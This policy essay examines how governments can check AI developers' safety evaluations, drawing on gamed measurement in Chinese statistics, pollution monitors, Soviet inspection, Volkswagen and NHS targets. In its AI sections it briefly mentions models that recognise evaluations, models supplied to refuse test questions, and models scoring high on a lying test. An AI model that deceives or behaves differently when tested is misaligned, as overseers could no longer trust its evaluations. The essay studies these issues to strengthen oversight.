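Recent agreements on "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company over a longer period, show how much the companies control. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this would help. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model shortly before release, but the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and hopes to do this work itself, but its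 point about timing holds whoever does it.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible partners but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Nobody outside the company could require OpenAI to keep the original terms.

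OpenAI has also published principles for its assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the published report describes only the repaired system, readers won't learn how the company performed before the auditor arrived. Gujarat had a similar weakness under both sets of rules, because plants knew when the auditor would visit and could run their pollution controls harder on those days.

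### Friends, donors and former colleagues

Critics also question evaluators' personal and financial ties. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the disclosure and argues that METR staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. Gyges adds that METR has too few people to oversee Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will.

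The point about access is the most serious of these, because METR can't fix it by hiring more staff or moving offices. The researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random, so they did not test whether people can fairly judge a company where their friends work.

Donors may also prefer certain results from the evaluators they fund. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes many evaluators as part of a network funded by effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors support much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. The movement's critics have attacked evaluators for these ties, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). A donor who fears an AI catastrophe may welcome alarming results, while one who owns shares in an AI company may prefer reassuring ones. An official needs to know both a donor's views and investments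 to tell which way the money might push an evaluator. According to Bak-Coleman, the forum's standard doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

### The case for letting the company choose

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord's approach a positive step in many ways. The practical arguments for company-hired auditors are speed, expertise and confidentiality.

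A government may take months to appoint an evaluator, while a company can sign a contract with one within days. Because developers release new models every few months, a government could make the appointment before a model is ready. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned auditors at the start of each year, before the visits began. A regulator could similarly assign an evaluator to each developer in January for all the models it released that year.

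Expertise is harder to arrange. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science, and *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) notes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A developer may know better than a regulator which outsiders understand its models, but the same specialists could do the work whoever chose them, just as the same audit firms worked under both systems in Gujarat.

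A shortage of specialists weakens a lottery. If a country had four qualified evaluators and two had ties to a particular developer, only the other two could be drawn, and both would expect to be assigned to that developer again. Changing evaluators every year would also waste the time they spent learning the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to get to know a client.

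The strongest argument for letting developers choose their auditors is confidentiality. An evaluator with deep access may see unreleased models, security weaknesses and training methods that competitors or foreign governments would like to steal. A developer has good reason to refuse an evaluator that has poor security or a rival's backing. But a regulator could address this concern without letting the developer choose. It could allow the developer to object to a particular evaluator for a stated reason, then draw another name.

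Defenders of company-hired auditors can also argue that a developer may choose a strict evaluator to convince sceptical customers. OpenAI voluntarily signed with four credible evaluators. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But a developer may hire a strict auditor while it expects good results, then replace it when the results get worse. An official who receives a favorable audit should therefore ask whether the developer has changed auditors recently and, if so, speak to the previous one.

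## Taking the measurement out of the reporter's hands

An auditor who checks a developer's records still depends on tests that the developer ran. Governments can go further and have someone else do the measuring. China did this for economic growth and air pollution, the Soviet Union for the quality of factory goods, and the European Union for car exhaust. The officials and companies being judged often found another way to influence the measurements, so what happened later matters as much as the first results.

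### Survey teams in Chinese counties

In 2005 China's national statistics bureau placed survey teams in about 40 percent of counties to collect data such as consumer prices, household incomes and grain output. The bureau appointed and paid these teams, so unlike the local statistics office, they did not depend on the county's leaders. In 2009 the bureau also had the teams check whether the county had falsified its statistics. A team that found false figures could report them directly to the bureau. Penalties ranged from a warning to dismissal, and the rules also covered leaders who failed to notice severe distortion, so a leader couldn't just blame the statisticians.

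Nian used the night-lights formula to compare exaggeration in counties with and without teams. After 2009, yearly exaggeration fell by 0.58 percentage points in counties with teams, relative to the others. That is about 5 percent of the growth they reported. Night lights in the counties with teams hardly changed, so the difference came from the reporting, not the economy. Nian found no such drop in 2005, when the teams arrived but had no power to check statistics.

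The bureau might have put its teams in counties where reporting was going to become more honest anyway. But most of the teams had developed from older agricultural survey teams, which the bureau had assigned to counties in 1984 by random sampling within each province. When Nian used only that earlier assignment, the estimated drop was 0.49 points, nearly the same.

The effect lasted until at least 2018. It was smaller in provinces with weak institutions, where local leaders could more easily interfere or collude with the teams. It was also smaller under younger leaders, who had more to gain from promotion. The teams may also have pushed leaders to work harder for real growth. New company registrations rose by about 5 percent in the teams' counties, though this estimate is imprecise.

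But the counties still calculated their own GDP, and officials in Guanghan were still inventing company data for 2018. In 2019 the national bureau took over calculating provincial GDP, and provincial bureaus began calculating their cities' GDP. When the national bureau revised the 2018 figures after an economic census, it cut Tianjin's GDP by more than a quarter and Shandong's by about 13 percent, and raised the GDP of some other provinces. The provinces' combined GDP had long been higher than the national figure, but now roughly matched it.

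Matching totals are weak evidence of accuracy, because the same bureau now calculates both. The change did reduce the governors' influence. A city's figure must fit a provincial total that the governor doesn't set, so a governor gains less by letting cities exaggerate. But a central statistician who adds up false company accounts, like those from Guanghan, will still get a false total.

### Automatic pollution monitors

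Chinese cities also used to report their own air pollution. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the city's pollution index was below 100. The share of blue-sky days determined 20 of the 100 points in a city's environmental grade, which fed into officials' evaluations. Between 2006 and 2010, a city got no points if fewer than 30 percent of its days were blue-sky days, all 20 if more than 85 percent were, and a proportionate number in between. Between those thresholds, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point.

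*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined confidential daily records from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. In about half of the cities, the readings for PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide) had a suspicious break at the cut-off for a blue-sky day. Readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted, showed no such break. The anomalies tended to occur on days with little wind but good visibility, when residents couldn't easily tell that the air was bad. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that officials had manipulated between 4 and 16.8 percent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year.

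The central government automated the monitoring network in stages, mostly in 2012 and 2013. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) examines the effects at 654 stations in 123 cities. The instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same, but readings now went to Beijing in real time. Previously, local officials had collected them and could leave out the worst hours. The ministry also raised the minimum number of days in a yearly average from 60 to 324.

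Reported PM10 jumped as soon as a city switched to automated monitoring and then stayed higher. The average increase was 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average level after automation. Satellite readings showed no jump. Greenstone and colleagues could test 74 cities individually and found clear underreporting in 33 of them. Underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. Some cities switched before their deadline and may have picked a season with cleaner air to hide their earlier underreporting, but that would have made the jump look smaller than it was.

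Since cities could no longer edit the readings, some officials interfered with the air that reached the instruments. In February 2016 a monitoring station in the Chang'an district of Xi'an moved to a university roof. Li Sen, who ran the district's air monitoring, kept a key and memorized the password, according to an account of the court case on InforMEA, a United Nations environmental law portal. Li and his subordinates stuffed cotton into the samplers, and two of them later deleted surveillance footage. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports 28 acts of tampering in about a month. Li told the court that the head of the district's environmental bureau had ordered him "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings".

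The cotton left a pattern that the central monitoring staff could see from Beijing:

| PM10 readings, March 2016 | Chang'an station | Average of nearby stations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. | 361 → 213 | 316 → 361 |
| 6 March, 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. | 188 → 426 | 318 → 310 |
| 6 March, 5 p.m. to 7 p.m. | 426 → 309 | 310 → 304 |

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) notes that officials sometimes took the cotton out when the readings became too low. This probably explains why the figure more than doubled within an hour on 6 March. The court sentenced five people in Chang'an to between 15 and 22 months in prison, and two officials in another Xi'an district went to prison for the same thing. By the time the central staff noticed, the environment ministry had received weeks of false readings, and it used them in its ranking of 74 cities.

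### Private firms take over the stations

In response, the ministry handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms in 2016. As in the Gujarat experiment, the cities could not choose the firm and did not pay it. But a city could still hire the firm for other work, such as running the city's own, less important monitors.

Fisman and colleagues found that many cities colluded with their assigned firms. Among cities and firms that did any business with each other, the probability that a city would sign a contract with its assigned firm rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, relative to other pairs. The average probability for all pairs in 2015 was 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a city signed such a contract, the pollution readings from its stations fell, but satellite readings did not. Fisman and colleagues estimate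 that collusion cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of the improvement from the reform in these cities.

*Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (Yang, 2026) raises some good objections. The satellite figures cover a radius of 10 kilometres around each station. If a city moved polluting activity from the streets next to the station to a site 5 kilometres away, the station's readings would fall without any falsification, while the satellite's would not. A city might also hire the assigned firm just because the firm was already working there. And the contracts were small, so a firm would have risked a lot for little gain by falsifying data. These objections make the estimate of 65 to 130 percent doubtful, but they don't easily explain why only cities with promotable leaders signed more contracts.

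Yang also describes a documented case in Linfen, Shanxi province, where people blocked the air inlets, sprayed water on the sensors and switched equipment off at night, lowering the readings by 30 to 50 percent. In 2018 the authorities detained 16 people, including staff of the private operator. Even so, Yang thinks the reform was useful because a city that could once alter its readings for free now had to pay for a contract.

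Automatic monitors at Chinese power stations may have had a similar weakness. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) found that sulphur dioxide readings from chimney monitors fell by 13.9 percent after a tighter limit took effect in July 2014. Satellite measurements fell by only about half as much. Satellites also pick up sulphur dioxide from other sources, so this doesn't mean that half of the reported improvement was false. But the paper also found that the two measures agreed less in regions where the limit had tightened most, which is where plants had the strongest reason to cheat. The limit in those regions was 50 milligrams per cubic metre, compared with 200 elsewhere, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Tracking emissions in China*.

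An accurate sensor can also distort what officials do. In 2003, China began to judge local leaders by readings from several hundred water monitoring stations. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* explains that leaders cracked down on factories just upstream of a station and neglected those just downstream, because a station registers only pollution from upstream. The readings could all be correct while the river as a whole remained dirty.

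Local officials can also switch a monitor off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* found that an air monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33 percent fewer samples on days when local authorities had forecast bad air. An official who looked only at the recorded values would have seen nothing wrong.

### Resident inspectors in Soviet factories

A resident inspector can see things that a sensor misses. From 1930 the Soviet defence ministry stationed military representatives in the factories that supplied it. They watched production, tested finished weapons and could refuse to accept them. By 1940 there were 20,281 representatives, perhaps 30 to 50 in a typical workplace (Harrison and Simonov 2000, *Voenpriemka*).

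Every Soviet factory also had its own quality control department, but officials at all levels helped conceal defects so that the factory could fulfil its plan. The military representatives answered only to the defence ministry, which had little to gain from a large number of rifles if they were bad, since its own soldiers would have to use them.

In the 1930s many factories resisted the military's inspectors by citing official secrecy to hide what their products cost to make. In 1935 the ministry paid 123,900 roubles a ton for a chemical the documents call V-10, which cost no more than 70,000 to make. Poor quality was harder to hide because the inspectors tested the goods, so a factory had to win them over. Western researchers disagreed about how often that happened. One suggested that inspectors sometimes adjusted the records so that a factory appeared to meet its plan in two successive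 months and kept its bonuses.

The military inspectors were still at work in the 1980s, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried a similar system, called *gospriyemka* or "state acceptance", for civilian goods. In January 1987 the government sent independent state inspectors into about 1,500 enterprises, which together produced a fifth of the country's industrial output.

In January and February, factories had to hold back an average of 10 to 20 percent of their output for repair, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987). Industrial production fell below its level of a year earlier, partly because of bad weather. Workers lost bonuses when inspectors rejected their products, and the head of one brigade complained that average earnings had dropped by 30 percent. The Soviet press reported at least five work stoppages.

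By March, managers had found ways around the inspectors. One enterprise delayed its checks until dark, when defects were harder to see. In Latvia, bicycles and mopeds that had failed inspection went straight to the shops. At least four factories called workers back after the inspectors had gone home, then shipped what they made. In one plant, an inspector gave in after managers sent back the same faulty scales four times in a day.

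Many factories also got official exemptions. A television factory in Vitebsk persuaded its inspectors to limit the number and kinds of defects they would record. An instrument plant near Moscow obtained more than 40 "temporary" changes to its technical documents that let it keep making substandard goods. Some of these requests were reasonable, because factories with old machines and poor supplies couldn't meet the standard.

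Soviet officials announced that rejections had fallen by 20 percent in the second quarter. Some products had improved, but rejections also fell when inspectors let defects through, so the figure couldn't show how much quality had improved. The CIA did not know whether Moscow had quietly decided to relax inspections or its opponents had forced it to. Gorbachev still praised the inspection system in public, and the government planned to extend it to another 727 enterprises.

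Gorbachev's plan to modernize industry depended on the machinery that government inspectors were rejecting, and ministries and managers still had output plans to fulfil. Military inspectors put less strain on factories because the defence ministry generally ended up covering production costs, including those of rejects. Weapons factories therefore lost little money on rejections, while civilian factories often took the loss out of their workers' pay.

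### Volkswagen and road tests

For decades, regulators judged a car's exhaust by a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group, had commissioned the work and expected American diesels to be clean. But a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed the laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

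Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and still found high emissions. In September 2015, when regulators would not approve its next models, the company admitted that its software could detect the laboratory test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move. The cars turned on their full emission controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

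The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and a government inspector standing next to them would have recorded the same false result. The road test succeeded because the software treated it as ordinary driving.

The European Commission had started preparing road tests before the scandal. They became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. In each test, a car fitted with portable instruments drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, along country roads and on a motorway. Since 2020 the Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine their makers up to €30,000 per car.

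Many diesels would have failed a road test, so European governments agreed to a generous margin. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but at first a car could emit 2.1 times as much in the road test, or 168 milligrams. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the margin in court and won in 2018, but a higher court later ruled that the cities had no right to bring the case. The EU later cut the margin to 1.43 times the limit and then, for the newest models, to 1.1. Unlike the Soviet inspectors, European regulators began with a lenient standard and made it stricter once manufacturers had had time to adapt.

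The road test can still miss some pollution because its rules limit the temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer has less reason to keep emissions low outside those limits.

### What the four designs would mean for AI

In most of these cases, the remaining distortion came from a step that the reporter still controlled, such as the companies' accounts in Guanghan or the air inlet in Xi'an. Soviet quality inspection had the further problem that the government could not bear the consequences of accurate results. An AI regulator could face either problem.

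**Government-run tests** would be the counterpart of central GDP accounting. Officials would write the questions, choose the tools and score the answers, so the developer that reported 46 percent on a test of dangerous biology could no longer get a low score through weak elicitation. But the developer would still supply the model, and could hand over a different version from the one it planned to release, or one that refused most of the questions. The testers would need a copy without the refusals, and a way to confirm that it was otherwise the same as the model planned for release. They would also need expert staff. China's environment ministry hired private firms to run its stations partly because it had too few technicians.

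**Logged and sealed test runs** would work like the automatic monitors. Software would record every run of an evaluation, including the model version, settings and answers, and immediately send a copy to storage that the developer could not edit. A regulator could then see whether 46 percent was the first result or the lowest of ten. The regulator should also require an explanation for any missing planned run, since a gap may hide a bad result, as it may have done in Jersey City.

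The seal would not protect against tampering before the recording began. A developer could first weaken the model's tools, much as Li put cotton in the sampler, and the log would accurately record a low score. In Xi'an, readings from neighbouring stations revealed the tampering. Scores from other evaluators on similar tests could reveal it for an AI model.

Resident evaluators could watch how a developer prepares a test and notice problems that would not appear in any log. The Soviet experience suggests that they should answer to someone who would suffer if the model proved dangerous, and that developers will cite secrecy to withhold some information from them. If the evaluators can block a release, the government should decide beforehand whether it will accept the delay, especially if its own agencies are waiting for the model. It should also count the exemptions it grants, because a fall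 in blocked releases could mean either that models have become safer or that the evaluators have given in.

**Sampling real use** would be the equivalent of the road test. A regulator could examine a random selection of conversations, with users' names removed, and see how often the safeguards failed. There would be no separate test for a model with evaluation awareness to recognize. But a sample could miss the most dangerous requests because they are rare. If one conversation in a million gave serious help to an attacker, a sample of 100,000 would contain none about nine times in ten. Covert tests like the GAO's can partly fill this gap, because testers can make the rare request as often as they like. Neither method covers a model that a company keeps for its own use, so a regulator worried about those models would need evaluators inside the company.

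## Setting targets, rewards and penalties so that honest reporting pays

Even when someone else does the measuring, an AI developer still supplies the model and much of the information about it. At each step the developer controls, a government needs honesty to be the better choice. A reporter who cares only about gains and losses will distort a figure when

G > p × (F + R)

Here G is the gain from the false figure, p is the chance of exposure, F is the penalty and R is the cost of a damaged reputation, such as lost customers. Many people would report honestly even if they could expect to gain by lying, but a regulator can't tell in advance who they are.

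### What the fines in AI laws amount to

California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The fine applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages that risk, and about whether it follows its own framework, according to AGORA's copy of the act. The state can also fine a developer for breaking its framework or failing to report an incident. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and only large developers face the fine. The act also bars smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for them. The bill originally had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

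The EU's maximum fine is much higher. *Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do so when a developer intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to a model for evaluation.

The two laws may treat weak elicitation differently. Under California's good-faith exemption, a developer that tested badly but had good reason to believe its result would probably escape a fine. In the EU, negligence is enough for a fine, and a developer that omitted nine of its ten test runs from an answer to the Commission might have supplied incomplete information.

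To see how far the fines deter lying, suppose that the developer that reported 46 percent on a test of dangerous biology had really scored 51. A score above 50 would have delayed the release by two months, costing the company, say, $200 million. Suppose also that the company has a yearly turnover of $20 billion, close to the rate Gallagher reports for Anthropic in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and that the lie has a 10 percent chance of being exposed.

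| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for one violation | $1 million | $600 million |
| Expected fine | $100,000 | $60 million |
| Chance of exposure needed for the fine alone to outweigh the gain | No chance is high enough | One in three |

California could count several violations, but even ten would bring a fine of only $10 million. The EU figure is also a maximum, and the Commission must keep fines proportionate to the gravity and duration of the offence.

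Damage to the company's reputation could be a stronger deterrent than either fine. At a 10 percent chance of exposure, that damage would have to cost the company about $2 billion to deter the lie in California, or $1.4 billion on top of the maximum EU fine. Two billion dollars is less than 0.3 percent of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives for OpenAI. For the largest developers, a scandal that slightly lowered their value could therefore outweigh either fine, but nobody knows whether a false safety figure would cause such a fall.

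Raising the chance of exposure usually deters misreporting more than raising the fine alone, because it increases the developer's expected loss from both the fine and the scandal. Very high fines can also lead developers who fear being punished for an honest mistake to report less, or to write so vaguely that nobody can prove them wrong.

### Who pays, and who can speak up

A fine deters less if the person who ordered the false figure doesn't pay it. China's Statistics Law, revised in September 2024, lets statistics offices fine a company up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) in serious cases of false reporting. Local leaders who falsify figures, or make others do so, face disciplinary action and public criticism instead of a fine. In Guanghan, fining companies would not have punished the officials who wanted the false GDP total. Their punishment would have depended on the same hierarchy that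 rewarded them for growth.

SB 53's fine falls on the company. A product manager who pressed for a weak test could keep a bonus many times larger than any personal share of the cost. A company could reduce this problem by requiring employees to repay such bonuses if the reported figure turns out to be false.

Protecting whistleblowers raises the chance of exposure. Suppose five employees know that the developer hid a score of 51, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The expected EU fine then rises to about $246 million, more than the $200 million gain. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so the chance could be much lower in a loyal team.

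SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

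These protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who saw the hidden result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections, although developers often use outside testers. The EU AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive, which does cover contractors.

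### A bonus for an accurate forecast

In 1971 the Soviet government also introduced a bonus formula meant to stop managers hiding spare capacity and encourage them to forecast honestly. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses how the formula worked.

1. Planners gave the enterprise a tentative target and a basic bonus for reaching it.
2. The manager announced a figure of his or her own. The planned bonus rose by β for each unit above the tentative target, or fell by β for each unit below it.
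3. At the end of the year, the manager received an extra α for each unit produced beyond the announced figure, or lost γ for each unit short of it.

The formula works if α is smaller than β, and β is smaller than γ. Suppose α, β and γ are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the tentative target is 100, and the manager knows the factory can produce 110.

| Manager announces | Change for the announcement | Change for actual output of 110 | Total added to basic bonus |
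|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 × 0.3 = +3 | 3 |
| 110 | 10 × 0.5 = +5 | 0 | 5 |
| 120 | 20 × 0.5 = +10 | 10 × 0.8 = −8 | 2 |

The manager earns 5 for ten units announced in advance but only 3 for ten unannounced units, so hiding capacity costs money. Promising units the factory can't produce costs more than it earns. The manager therefore earns the most by announcing exactly 110.

Few managers know their output in advance. Weitzman showed that a manager who is unsure of output and wants the highest average bonus will announce a figure that the factory has a (γ − β) ÷ (γ − α) chance of reaching. Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 percent. A manager who dislikes risk will announce a lower figure.

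One limit of the formula is that Weitzman assumed planners knew the true output. If they accept whatever the manager reports, the manager can announce a target of 120, produce 110, report 120 and earn 10 instead of 5. The formula would then reward inflated reports, so it needs an independent check on output.

Second, honest reporting must not raise the next target. Announcing 110 earns 5 this year, but if planners then make 110 the tentative target, the same output will add nothing to the bonus in later years. The Soviet rules tried to prevent this by fixing targets and coefficients for five years at a time. Weitzman thought this eased the problem but didn't remove it, because good performance could still lead to a harder plan later. He called the formula clever but wanted to see it in practice before making a final judgment.

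### Hard targets in English health care

English health targets provide better evidence on what happens when a single threshold carries a large penalty. From 2001 the government rated hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) from zero to three stars each year, largely on whether they met waiting-time targets, and it later rated ambulance services too. Newspapers published the results, and managers of organizations with no stars could lose their jobs. Scotland and Wales, which had followed much the same health policies as England until 1999, did not adopt the ratings.

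English ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Only three services did so in 2000–01, but 26 out of 31 did in 2004–05. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how some of them cheated. Investigators found signs in about a third of the services that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some services' records showed a spike at eight minutes, like the bunching in Chinese cities' growth figures.

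Cheating doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports an official estimate that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by no more than 6 percent, while some services had improved by up to 20 percent. Scotland and Wales, which had the same target without the star ratings, reached fewer than 60 percent of urgent calls in time. When the Welsh service missed its target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65 percent and then to 60.

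That estimate covers only altered times. English services also decided which calls were urgent enough to count and when to start the clock. The share of calls they counted ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent, and they started the clock at different moments. The improvement was therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

English hospital emergency departments had to treat, admit or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. In 2004–05 the official figure was 96 percent, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had been seen in that time. Bevan and Hood also report that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours of entering. But in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman studied all 155 English hospital trusts and found dramatically shorter waits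 between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that a four-hour target for emergency departments both distorted hospitals' behavior and helped patients. Departures spiked at four hours, and hospitals apparently admitted some patients just to meet the target. Yet the target shortened waits by an estimated 19 minutes among the patients it affected, and 14 percent fewer of them died within 30 days. Because the data began after the target did, the researchers had to infer from the distribution of waiting times how long patients would otherwise have waited. The result also depends on staff not having chosen healthier patients to hurry through, an assumption that the patients' recorded characteristics support.

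*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland and found that targets cut the average wait for planned hospital treatment by 13 days, with no measurable rise in deaths. Hospitals at greater risk of missing the target treated more patients, but they also removed or suspended more from the waiting list. The death rates cover only patients who were treated, so they would not capture harm to anyone who dropped off the list. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that England improved relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, but that the comparison was sensitive to which data were used.

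The critics and defenders of the targets were partly answering different questions. Bevan and Hood asked whether people gamed the figures, while the comparative studies mostly examined whether patients were better off on balance, and both can be true. The evidence of real improvement is strongest where researchers could use death records, which hospital managers had little opportunity to alter. It is weaker for ambulances, where staff could type in a new response time. Bevan and Hamblin suggested also measuring how often patients' hearts started beating again after a cardiac arrest, because that rate should have risen if response times had really improved.

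Hospitals could also meet their targets honestly. Propper and colleagues point out that the government announced the waiting-time targets years ahead, tightened them in steps and provided more money. Most people agreed that waits were too long. A Soviet factory with no steel, or Ryazan after it had run out of cattle, had much less chance of reaching its target honestly.

Outcomes that no target covered could get worse. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. A threshold can also weaken the motive to improve further. Medical Xpress' *Strong evidence of 'threshold effect' for NHS 18-week waiting list target* (2023) reports that hospitals' efforts under a later 18-week target tailed off once they had met it. Basing each hospital's next target on its past results would keep up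 the pressure to improve, but Bevan and Hood note that it would also strengthen the ratchet effect.

A developer with a safeguards target is in a similar position to an English hospital. It can raise its score honestly by improving its safeguards, and outsiders can check the result on the public model. But to meet a limit on dangerous capability honestly, it has to remove an ability from the model, which may be difficult or make the model less useful for legitimate research. Weakening the test is much easier. The English results therefore support hard targets for safeguards more than hard limits on dangerous capability scores.

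### When a high danger score is expensive

Developers have felt this pressure under their own rules. Anthropic's earlier framework could have required the company to slow down if a model crossed certain thresholds. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet the framework's safety thresholds.

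Gallagher also describes a rule that xAI set for itself in August 2025, not to release any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the rule didn't apply to coding models. It later released another model that scored 49 percent, though a single result just under the limit isn't evidence of manipulation.

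Penalties for breaking a framework can also lead a developer to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law. According to Gallagher, it defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments remained in a voluntary document. A regulator that penalizes broken promises therefore also needs to set a minimum for what developers must promise.

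**Graded duties** would reduce the gain from understating a score. For example, each point above 40 percent could add three days of extra testing before release, replacing the two-month delay above 50 percent. A developer that reported 46 instead of 51 would then face 18 extra days instead of 33. The 15 days saved would be worth about $50 million at the same daily cost, compared with $200 million under the hard threshold. The maximum EU fine would outweigh that gain if the chance of exposure were above about 8 percent.

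The objection is that every developer scoring above 40 would now have a small reason to understate its score. Some dangers may also call for a full set of safeguards or none, because an attacker needs only one gap.

A version of the Soviet formula could deal with the first problem if an outside evaluator later repeated the test. Say the developer pays a fee of 5 units for each point it announces. It pays 8 for each further point that the evaluator finds, and gets back 3 for each announced point that the evaluator doesn't find. If the evaluator finds 51, the totals are:

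| Developer announces | Total fee |
|---|---|
| 46 | 230 + 40 = 270 |
| 51 | 255 |
| 56 | 280 − 15 = 265 |

An honest developer pays the least here, but only because the evaluator found the true score. If weaker elicitation had led the evaluator to a score of 46, an honest developer would pay 240 and one that had announced 46 would pay 230. So outside evaluators would need to test at least as well as the developer, which many can't yet do.

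**Credit for disclosing bad results** would reduce how much developers lose by being honest. A regulator could promise a faster review to any developer that reported a score above the threshold, cutting the two-month delay to 40 days. The gain from hiding the score would fall from $200 million to about $133 million. Without any such reward, St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work. But Bevan and Hood warn that honest organizations may start gaming once they learn what they lose by reporting honestly.

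Developers could try to earn credit by disclosing harmless faults while hiding serious ones, so the regulator should give credit only for results that trigger a duty. The credit should reduce only waiting time and paperwork, because excusing a developer from safeguards in return for honest reporting would put the public at risk.

**One body could collect the figures and another could decide on penalties.** California partly does this. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries about internal models, but only the attorney general can sue. A developer's staff might be more open with a body that couldn't punish their company.

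But information without consequences may have little effect. Bevan and Hamblin report that Scotland for years published hospital death and readmission rates in a form designed not to damage reputations, and that evaluations found hospital staff rarely used them. In Wales, according to *Naming & Shaming* (2009), hospitals that missed their waiting-time targets were seen as likely to receive extra resources. It would be worse still if a body learned of a dangerous model but couldn't act on the information.

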